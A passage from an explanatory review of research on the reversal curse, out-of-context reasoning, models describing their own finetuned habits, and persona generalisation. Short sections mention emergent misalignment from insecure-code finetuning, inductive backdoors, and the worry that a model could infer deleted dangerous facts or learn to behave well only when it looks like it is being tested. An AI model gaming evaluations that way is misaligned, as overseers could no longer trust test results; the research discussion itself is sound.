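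Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the celebrity test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The Cruise example would now be of little use, because papers on the reversal curse state that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, and newer models' training data probably includes those papers.

The closest recent evidence is in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026). They finetuned several models on parent–child pairs from the celebrity study, in one direction only. Qwen-3.5 4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, then correctly answered 99% to 100% of questions in the trained direction and 1% to 3% in the reverse direction. So the reversal curse still affects at least some newer models, though this result doesn't show how a leading model would do on facts from pretraining.

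### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Call the name A and the description B. Because the model reads from left to right, it has already read the name by the time it has to predict the description. Training on the sentence therefore raises

P(B | "A is"),

the probability that the description comes next after the name. To answer the reversed question, the model needs a high value of

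P(A | "B is"),

the probability that the name comes next after the description. The training sentence never requires this prediction. The model does have to predict the name at the start of the sentence, but at that point it has not yet read the description.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show how this plays out in the weights of a very simple model. In the simplest case, the model is a square table, with a row for every token it can read and a column for every token that can come next. If W(A,B) is the weight in row A and column B, then

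P(B | A) = exp W(A,B) / Σ exp W(A,v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training on the sequence "A B" minimises −log P(B | A). This quantity depends only on row A, so the update raises W(A,B), lowers the other weights in that row, and changes nothing else. The reverse probability is

P(A | B) = exp W(B,A) / Σ exp W(B,v),

which depends only on row B. If row B starts out with nothing but zeros and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, P(A | B) remains at 1/1,000 even when P(B | A) has come close to 1.

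In a real network, tokens share weights instead of having separate rows, so learning about one pair can affect another. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analysed a version in which each token is a random vector, and trained it on many other pairs in both orders. The model could have learned from these pairs that the relation is reversible. They prove that if the vectors have enough dimensions, the model can learn the training data almost perfectly and still do badly on the one reversed pair missing from it. They find the same asymmetry in one-layer transformers, under further assumptions.

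A network could in principle learn to store facts symmetrically, because pretraining data often states a fact in both orders, sometimes in the same document. Berglund and colleagues don't rule this out, but their results suggest that the models they tested had not learned to. In their sketch of an explanation, an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. It would make sense to add information about A to the representation of B as well, but the update is "myopic", meaning that it depends on how well the model predicts B now, not on whether it will have to predict A later.

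Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the reversal curse arises because a network's representations of the same concept are inconsistent and those of different concepts are entangled. Balesni and colleagues similarly suspect that a model represents "Hay" differently when it is an answer than when it is the subject of a question. Wang and Sun built a model with a different design that learns to predict internal representations, and report that it overcame the reversal curse without specially prepared data.

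### Why the same reversal is easy in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues also put the invented facts in the prompt, along with three solved examples. GPT-3 models of every size, including the smallest (350 million parameters), then reversed the facts with 97% to 100% accuracy.

The prediction is different here. The model no longer needs P(A | "B is"), but something like

P(A | "A is B. Who is B?"),

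where the answer is already part of the text it is reading. A transformer can look back from the question to the earlier mention of the description, find the name next to it and copy it. It doesn't matter that the name came first, since both are in the context window. When the fact is only in the weights, there is no sentence to look back at. The description has to bring up the name by itself, and training has not given it any connection to the name.

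People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as the models' complete failure to reverse a fact.

### When the reverse does not follow

The "is" in "A is B" can mean different things. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, and the film has only one director, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. Here "is" means identity, so the reverse follows logically. "John is tall" describes John without identifying him, so it doesn't follow that anything tall is John. Zhu and colleagues use this example to explain why developers can't simply train models with a symmetric rule that strengthens both directions at once, since it might teach the model to write "tall is John".

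Other relations have a valid reverse, but under another name. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" becomes "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", so reversing the fact also requires matching "mother" with its inverse, "son". Jeon and colleagues therefore define the task more generally. A model is trained on a fact in which A stands in relation R to B, then asked for A, given B and the inverse relation. If the fact doesn't support the reversed question, answering A is a mistake.

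The reverse question may also have many right answers. A model trained on "Ann was born in Lyon" has no reason to pick Ann over others when asked to name a person born there, so a low probability for "Ann" would not be a failure of logic. The celebrity test has a mild form of this problem, because a parent may have several children. The invented descriptions were meant to rule this out.

A model that fails to output "B is A" might still have inferred it, because models learn to predict what people write, which isn't always what is true. But that is less plausible here because the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

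### Training on reversed text

If the model fails because it never has to predict the name from the description, one remedy is to train it to do so. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and a reversed copy of it. In one version, they reversed the order of the words. In another, they did the same but kept names intact, so that "Cruise was born ... to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" became "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to ... born was Cruise". In a third, they cut the text into pieces of random length and reversed the order of the pieces. The model still reads from left to right, but in the reversed copy Pfeiffer comes first, so the model has to predict Cruise after seeing her name.

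They finetuned Llama 2 7B on text about invented celebrities of the same kind as before. The table shows accuracy on questions in the direction missing from the original text.

| Finetuning data | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed text, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed text, random pieces of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

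The second row shows that the model must see the answer intact. Keeping names intact helps it produce names, but leaves the words of each description in reverse order. The same was true in a test with meaningless code words, where reversing word by word gave 96% accuracy on two-word names but 2% on five-word names. Without reversed text, the model scored zero on this test, although it had seen half of the pairs in both orders.

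In pretraining, the gains were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions, and compared them with one trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. When asked for the celebrity child of a given parent and allowed ten attempts, the best reversed version was right 10.4% of the time and the ordinary model 3.9%. Models this small get few of these facts right in either direction. On standard benchmarks, the version trained on text reversed in random pieces averaged 48.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 49.4%.

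These results support the explanation above, since the model readily answers from B to A once it has been trained to predict in that direction. They don't show that it can infer one direction from the other, because the reversed copy already contains the conclusion, though in scrambled grammar.

### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a remedy that adds statements that are true by definition to the training data, such as that the name of Bob is Bob. It doesn't add the reversed fact.

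The researchers paired real first names at random to make 100 married couples and finetuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. For each couple, the data contained three questions with answers: the name of Alice's husband (Bob), the wife of Alice's husband (Alice), and the name of Bob (Bob). They repeated the first question six times because only that one shows who married whom. They then asked the model for the wife of Bob. No training question that mentions Bob has "Alice" as its answer.

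The model answered about 50% of these questions correctly, compared with nearly zero when it had learned only who each woman's husband was. Results were similar for parents and children.

The recipe seems to work by turning the reversal into a different inference. From the training data, the model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. If it treats "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as the same person, it can conclude that Bob's wife is Alice. Ma and colleagues compare this with learning that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then inferring that another person who lives in Japan also speaks Japanese. They prove that the two tasks are mathematically equivalent for their simplified network.

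They also prove that a one-layer transformer learns nothing about the reversed questions from the forward facts alone, but can answer them once the identity statements are added. The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions, which are roughly the simplest tables of weights that fit the data. It also assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

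The remedy is fragile in a real language model. The model failed again when "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", although both are trivially true. It learned to copy the name in the question instead, and said that the wife of Bob was Bob about 60% of the time. Accuracy was near 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

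Still, this is better evidence of inference than success with reversed text. Guessing among 100 possible wives would be right about 1% of the time, and the model was never trained to go from any of these husbands to his wife.

### Models that fill in gaps

Another remedy is to train the model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained this way, could name the person from the description about 80% of the time after learning the facts with the name first, while Llama scored 0%. Finetuning Llama with some of this two-sided training raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

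Masked diffusion models are language models built entirely on this idea. They are trained to fill in text with a random share of its tokens hidden. To write an answer, they start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues finetuned two of them, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, in the same way as the ordinary models. The table shows accuracy on the reversed questions.

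| Model | Type | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | Left to right | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Since these are real people, some models may have already learned some of the answers, which might explain Llama's 15.9%. But prior knowledge can't explain everything, because the probability LLaDA assigned to the right answer to the reversed question rose steadily as it trained on the forward facts.

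It may seem obvious why masking helps. If training hides the first part of "A is B", the model sees "\_\_\_ is B" and has to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is not yet the reversed question. The training example teaches

P(A in position 1 | B in position 3),

whereas the question "B is \_\_\_" requires

P(A in position 3 | B in position 1).

In the one-layer model of Jeon and colleagues, a visible B supports A as the hidden word with strength α × Y(A,B). Y(A,B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and is the same wherever the words stand. α is how strongly the blank attends to B, and depends on their positions. Training on "\_\_\_ is B" increases Y(A,B), and the reversed question, "B is \_\_\_", uses the same link. The blank must also attend to B in the new arrangement. Jeon and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a blank that attends strongly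 to B on one side tends to do so on the other.

They tested this by training one-layer models on sequences of ten tokens that contained a pair of letters in a fixed order, varying only how the model encodes positions. Accuracy on reversed pairs was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored link, 43.1% with RoPE, which most current language models use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, for which the theory predicts the best transfer. All three models learned the trained order almost perfectly, and a comparable left-to-right model scored 0% on the reverse. Changing the position encoding had the predicted effect, which is good evidence for the theory in small models. For LLaDA and Dream, the evidence is only that the expected correlations are present.

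### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might have a single representation of the fact that it can use in either direction, or it might have learned two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, April 2026) presents evidence that the two directions are learned as separate facts.

The researchers compared two kinds of two-sided training. They trained BERT, an older Google model, with its original masked method, and trained Gemma 3 4B, a small left-to-right model, to restore a sentence after reading a copy with gaps. Most facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. Models trained in the ordinary way scored close to zero on the reversed questions. The researchers then repeated the two-sided training without ever hiding A, so the models never had to predict it from B.

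| Dataset | BERT-style masking | Left-to-right model with gapped copies | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations (small models trained from scratch) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Reading the text from both sides was therefore not enough. The models could answer with A only if training had made them predict A.

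The researchers also compared the network's internal states when it went from A to B and from B to A. These states were far apart. If the network had one representation of the fact, they should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. A simple classifier also failed to find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, it could not distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. With BERT-style masking, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same A. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear connection between the two directions remains possible.

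This is compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which forward training strengthens a link that the reversed question also uses. That link always runs from B to A, whether the blank comes before or after B. The link from A to B is a separate number, Y(B,A). Coda-Forno and colleagues describe these two links as two entries. Masked training strengthens both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. If training never hides A, it doesn't strengthen the link from B to A, so accuracy falls to zero.

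On this reading, the sentence "A is B" trains masked models in both directions, so they learn "B is A" without deducing it. The identity bridge is harder to explain this way. It trains the model to produce "Alice", but never from "Bob", so the model has to make that connection itself. How the finetuned Llama stores the result is an open question.

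## Finetuning on scattered observations and asking for the pattern

In the experiments described so far, the training documents stated every premise, such as that Russ is married to Hay. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the model has to infer facts from small hints instead. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They wanted to know whether a model could use hints in the remaining documents to recover a dangerous fact that developers had deleted from its training data.

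Their definition begins with a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city. One process, φ_T, generates training documents from *z*, and another, φ_E, generates test questions:

D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ φ_T(z),  Q ~ φ_E(z).

The experimenter finetunes a model on D, then asks it the questions in Q with none of the documents in the prompt. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well should require learning *z*, not just getting better at predicting more documents of the same kind.

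### A city known only by its distances

In the main example, the model learns about a place called City 50337, which is really Paris. Two sample documents give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km and from Santiago as 11,800 km. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounded it to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure it had memorised. If *c* is the known city and *r* the printed distance in kilometres, a document therefore establishes only that

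|distance(z, c) − r| ≤ 250 km.

For Sydney, this describes a ring on the globe about 500 km wide that contains Paris, London and Bamako, the capital of Mali. The distance from Santiago rules out Bamako, which is only about 8,400 km away. It doesn't rule out London, because London and Paris are almost equally far from Santiago, as they are from Sydney.

To distinguish Paris from London, the model needs the distance to a city in another direction. Cairo is about 3,200 km from Paris and 3,500 km from London, so a document giving 3,200 km would exclude London. But random error might make the document give 3,400 km, which fits both, and the model would then need more documents.

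The training set had 25,225 documents about five hidden places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). The documents gave distances and compass directions between these places and 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new code numbers for the places each time. When asked which city a code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. To check for guessing, the researchers used a baseline of how often the model gave the same city for the other codes, so a model that always said "Paris" would not have scored above it.

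They also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in the hidden city. The wrong answers were dishes from nearby countries, so the options for Paris included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. GPT-3.5 gave the right dish a probability of 57% on average. This question requires a further step, from the city to its cuisine, and no training document mentions food.

The training and test prompts both included a fixed instruction that described the numbers as a GPS company's codes for real cities. This made the task easier, because the model only had to infer which city each code stood for.

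The choice of famous cities also mattered, evidently because GPT-3.5's answers depended on how well it already knew each candidate as well as on the distances. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model mistook it for Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

### Coins, functions and odd sums

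The other four tasks use the same method with different kinds of hidden value. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What one training document shows | Hidden value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a coded city and a known one | The city | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The probability of heads | Usually knew which side was likelier, but was poor at exact values |
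| Functions | An output of a function with a random name | The function | Wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | The pair of functions | Low scores, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | The value of each variable, 0 or 1 | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

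The coins are the clearest evidence that a model can combine many documents. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell a 70%-heads coin from an 80%-heads coin correctly nine times out of ten. Over 122 flips, the two coins average about 85 and 98 heads, and chance typically shifts either count by about five.

When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model favoured 0.8, but the models trained on the 0.8 coin favoured it more strongly. This difference alone was enough to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. However, a user who simply asked a model for the answer would often have got the wrong one. GPT-3.5 also failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones.

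In the Functions task, a document might show that a function turns 19 into 6. The function could be dividing by three and rounding down, or subtracting 13, so the model needs other pairs to tell which. Success varied a lot between similar functions. GPT-3.5 gave the right definition of *x* − 1 about 65% of the time but never learned to define *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference. Models did well even on *x* + 883, which counts against their suspicion that unusual functions might be harder because pretraining data contains fewer examples of them.

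The models could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, although they had been trained only in the other direction. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. The researchers attribute it to pretraining, which has already taught the model how to invert simple functions. Once the model has identified the function as "add 14", it can subtract 14, but it has no similar way to get from a film description to the name Daphne Barrington.

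Combining two hidden functions was much harder. The models beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20 when they had to add or subtract the outputs. They achieved even these results only after training on worked combinations of other functions. Balesni and colleagues had similar trouble getting models to combine two invented facts.

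In most of these tasks, the model could attach what it learned to a name, such as "City 50337". Real training data may offer no such label, so the Mixture of Functions task omits it. Each model's training documents used two of five functions, one per document, without identifying which. The model still chose the right pair more often than the baseline and had some idea of how many functions there were. It may have attached the information to the format of the prompt instead of a name.

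The researchers also finetuned GPT-4 on every task except Functions, and it did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the kind it was trained on, only at answering the different kinds of questions used to test it. This suggests that the ability improves with scale, but OpenAI may have built or finetuned the two models differently. In the only comparison within a single model family, on Parity Learning, Llama 3 8B was better than the 70B version at stating a variable's value but worse at some tasks that required using it.

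### The same examples in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues found that models usually draw better conclusions from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in finetuning. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite here. When they put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and didn't let it write out any reasoning, it did worse than the finetuned models on every task and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. GPT-4o did better on Locations, but still worse than the finetuned models.

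The comparison is uneven because finetuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. But going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt brought little or no improvement, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers also chose the tasks to demonstrate inference after finetuning, and didn't try to get the best results from prompting.

The failure is evidence about when the reasoning happens. If a model can't find the pattern in 200 examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to recall thousands of them and find the pattern during one forward pass. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns the hidden value during finetuning and recalls it when it answers. This would be the gradual consolidation Evans described in his 2023 talk.

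### Models that describe their own habits

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model's own behaviour in *Tell me about yourself*. One habit they studied was a preference for risky options, the example Evans uses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes one of the test questions, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", to which the finetuned model answered "Risk-seeking". Models finetuned to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) adds that models could report their behaviour only "in some circumstances".

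A model finetuned to choose risky options might call itself "risk-seeking" without any self-knowledge, simply because the training made words about risk more likely. A stricter test needs a habit that can't be summed up in one word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes such a test by Plunkett and colleagues, who finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of an option counts. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge of how people or AI models decide.

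Another control is to reverse the finetuned behaviour and check whether the model's self-description changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, first finetuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model behave badly in general. They then finetuned it on data that reverses the effect. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did, although the prompts contained no examples of their behaviour.

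In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) give reason for caution about models' predictions of their own behaviour. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often models did things such as giving in when a user pushed back, under different conditions, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But when they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves also matched the model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did.

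The studies don't necessarily conflict. Finetuning on risky choices gives a model one strong, uniform habit that a common word describes. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they show many behaviours that vary with the situation, and most of their tests involved no finetuning on the behaviour. A model may be able to name a habit that recent training has exaggerated, yet be poor at describing how it ordinarily behaves.

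### From old bird names to a whole persona

A model sometimes adopts a pattern much broader than anything in its training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century when asked about other subjects. Finetuning on separate biographical details, each too general to identify anyone, also led a model to take on the identity of the historical figure who matched all of them.

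These two results differ in how well the data support the conclusion. Enough biographical details point to one person, much as enough distances point to Paris. The bird names fit a model that acts as if it were in the 19th century, but they fit equally well a modern model that only uses old names for birds. The finetuned model learned the broader pattern, though the data didn't favor it over the narrower one.

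The broader pattern isn't always what people would predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (January 2026), Terry finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples in which it named a favourite sports team. One version learned to prefer teams from the American South, and the other learned to prefer teams from coastal states. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, in line with each region's reputation.

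He then asked each model to rate its agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9. Both finetuned models' ratings differed from the original's in similar ways, with no clear political direction. Both models supported abortion and supported gun rights more than the original did. The original model almost always gave gay marriage a 9, but both finetuned models sometimes gave it a 1. When asked to explain that rating, the southern model sometimes defended it and sometimes replied that it should have been a 9.

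The shift is real, but it is weak evidence that the models inferred a regional identity. Terry suggests that they may have just learned to express opinions, since the training data consisted entirely of stated preferences and the original model usually denies having any. They may also have become less coherent, which would make their ratings vary more. The coastal model gave more incoherent explanations than the southern one. With only one finetuned model for each region, it is also hard to rule out an accident of training.

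Other personas spread more predictably. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often finetuned models showed an unsafe or a sycophantic persona on questions from the training domain and on questions from other domains. The two rates follow a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. A line fitted to all the models but one predicted the remaining model's results with a median R² of 0.94 for the sycophantic persona and 0.67 for the unsafe one, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. This method predicts how far a known persona spreads, but the sports experiment shows that it may be harder to know which persona a dataset will bring out.

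### From behaviour back to a described chatbot

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that has read a description of Pangolin will reply in German. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the opposite inference, from a set of replies in German to the conclusion that Pangolin wrote them. This is called abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn.

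The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. As in the original experiments, the data contained no examples of the behaviours. In the first experiment, they put examples of one behaviour in the conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

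After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time. Without any replies, it already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time, so only the increase is evidence that it inferred the name from the German. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

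In the second experiment, the training data also included the examples. The researchers finetuned the models in seven rounds on answers that never mentioned Axolotl and had a growing share of words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o learned this habit faster if it had already been trained on the descriptions. After four rounds, about half of its words began with vowels, a level that GPT-4o without the descriptions took seven rounds to reach. It also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this peaked after the second round. By the sixth, it did so less often than before the rounds began, even though its share of words beginning with vowels had grown. The descriptions did not significantly affect how fast GPT-4o mini learned.

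Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have made the model forget the earlier descriptions. They also attribute the difference between the two models to size. Both explanations are plausible, but each experiment used only one chatbot, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differ.

### Ability that comes and goes during pretraining

In most of these experiments, researchers finetuned a finished model and treated the result as a property of that model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead finetuned checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The finetuning data included coded cities and unnamed functions like those of Treutlein and colleagues. The ability to name the hidden city or function broke down and recovered suddenly as pretraining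 went on. Finetuning on insecure code had similarly erratic effects, making some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

The clearest figures come from related tests that put the evidence in the prompt. In one, the model was given about 90 biographical facts about a historical figure and had to name the person. From two trillion tokens of pretraining onwards, the largest OLMo 3 model named the right person about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who the person's doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

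Ordinary noise doesn't seem to explain these swings. The same models' scores on common benchmarks were stable, and one further step of training barely changed their answers. In another of the prompted tests, averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of processing text compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent pretraining data may determine which dominates.

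A failed experiment on one finished model is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because the same model might have succeeded if its developers had stopped pretraining slightly earlier or later. Success depends just as much on timing, so developers can't assume that the next version of a model will generalise in the same way.

### Inference or a link to a known concept

A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' summary of their paper on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research forum, questioned whether these results show reasoning at all. A model can discuss the function *x* − 176 even before finetuning, so it must already be able to represent that function. The invented name *f* initially has no connection to this representation. Finetuning strengthens whatever connections help predict the outputs, until *f* reliably activates "*x* − 176". On this view, the model can define and invert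 the function because of what it learned in pretraining, and finetuning adds only the link from the name to the concept.

One of the paper's authors accepted that such an explanation was possible, but pointed out that the models predicted new training examples much more reliably than they answered questions about the hidden value, so learning the data doesn't automatically produce the answers. The author later checked whether models that correctly extended a function to inputs outside the training range were also better at defining it. The correlation was only about 0.16, lower than expected if a single concept were behind both abilities. However, some of the wrong outputs looked like calculation errors, which would lower the correlation even if the model had identified the right function.

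Several other findings fit the view that finetuning activates a known concept. GPT-3.5 preferred Istanbul to the less familiar Ankara, and "risk-seeking" is an everyday description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small finetuning change could make models describe a trained habit. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal state, could reproduce the effect. So simple a change is unlikely to contain a new chain of reasoning.

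*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers more direct support in the case of personas. After training brought the network's representation of one persona closer to that of its default persona, the effects of later finetuning on the first persona spread more widely, as we would expect if habits spread through existing connections between personas. But this result doesn't explain how a model picks out the right city or function from thousands of observations.

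The successes with random values show that the concept doesn't have to be familiar. Few documents discuss *x* + 883, and GPT-4o could not have learned from any document which random weights it would later learn in finetuning. In these cases, the model must at least assemble a value from familiar parts. Finetuning must also select that value from many alternatives, which is an inductive step even if the selection happens gradually in the weights and the model only looks up the result afterwards.

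Researchers could separate the two explanations by using hidden patterns that a model has no ready description for. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt using a grid game the models had never seen. The models learned to play it through reinforcement learning but could not explain their moves when asked. This fits the activation view, but a model may also infer a pattern and be unable to explain it.

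Imran and colleagues propose different questions, though they did not run this test. If German replies bring up the name Pangolin by association, a model should be able to answer when asked its name, but struggle when asked which chatbot would *not* have written the replies or whether it is named after an amphibian. A model that reasons through the description should be able to answer those two questions as well.

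### Facts removed from the training data

Treutlein and colleagues worried mainly that a model could work out facts that developers had removed from the training data, as Evans had warned in his talk. For example, even if a developer deletes every statement of a fact about making a biological pathogen, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures might still imply it.

A second concern was about models that try to get around human oversight. The training data is unlikely to contain the exact prompts that developers use to test a model, but it may contain general discussions of testing methods. A model could piece these together and behave well only in situations that look like tests.

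The results support the first worry in principle, since no training document stated that City 50337 was Paris and GPT-3.5 still named Paris more than half the time. But the inference was far easier in these experiments than it would be in practice, because thousands of documents in nearly the same format gave evidence about a handful of hidden values. In pretraining, the relevant hints would be scattered among a vast number of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues note that the variety of pretraining documents could also help a model, but they thought models in 2024 were unlikely to make dangerous inferences of this kind, because the tasks they tested were simple and the results were still unreliable.

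Finetuning hid the name of Paris but left GPT-3.5's knowledge of the city intact, including its location and food, whereas filtering would remove the knowledge itself. A deleted fact that links two familiar things, such as a known substance and a known effect, would be the easiest to recover, because the model would only need to make the connection. A long procedure with unfamiliar steps would be much harder to recover, and none of the five tasks resembles one.

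A direct test would be to remove a harmless fact from a pretraining corpus but leave the indirect evidence for it, then ask a model trained on that corpus about the fact. Training a second model without the fact or the indirect evidence would show how often a model can guess the answer.

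## How training documents change what a model believes and does

Training documents can change a model's behaviour even when they contain no examples of that behaviour. The Pangolin experiments showed a weak form of this effect. For it to happen, the model has to learn a statement from the documents, connect it to a situation that doesn't mention it, and act on it.

This matters for AI safety because pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems, from science fiction to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model that applies these texts to itself could pick up habits that nobody trained it to have.

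### Learning which definitions to rely on

Training data often contradicts itself, so a model benefits from learning which texts it can rely on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether ordinary finetuning teaches this. They wrote six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as what the person did and where they lived. The questions referred to people by meaningless aliases, as in the earlier example of Cleopatra, and separate documents defined the aliases.

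Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers in the other training documents, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. This small example is based on theirs:

| Finetuning stage | Tag | Definition | Question and answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
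| First | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK |
| Second | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did. A model that uses both new definitions will answer "scientist" each time. If it has learned to treat the second tag as unreliable, it will be more likely to answer correctly for Darwin and to give another answer for Curie, such as "king".

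The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it trained the model to treat the tags differently. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

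They also varied how often each tag was right. When both tags were right half the time, the tags made no difference. In another test, the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time. The model then accepted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions showed which definitions were true.

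One result doesn't fit this account. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it hadn't seen before than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages. On these direct questions, the effect also appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

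### Why one tag teaches more than the other

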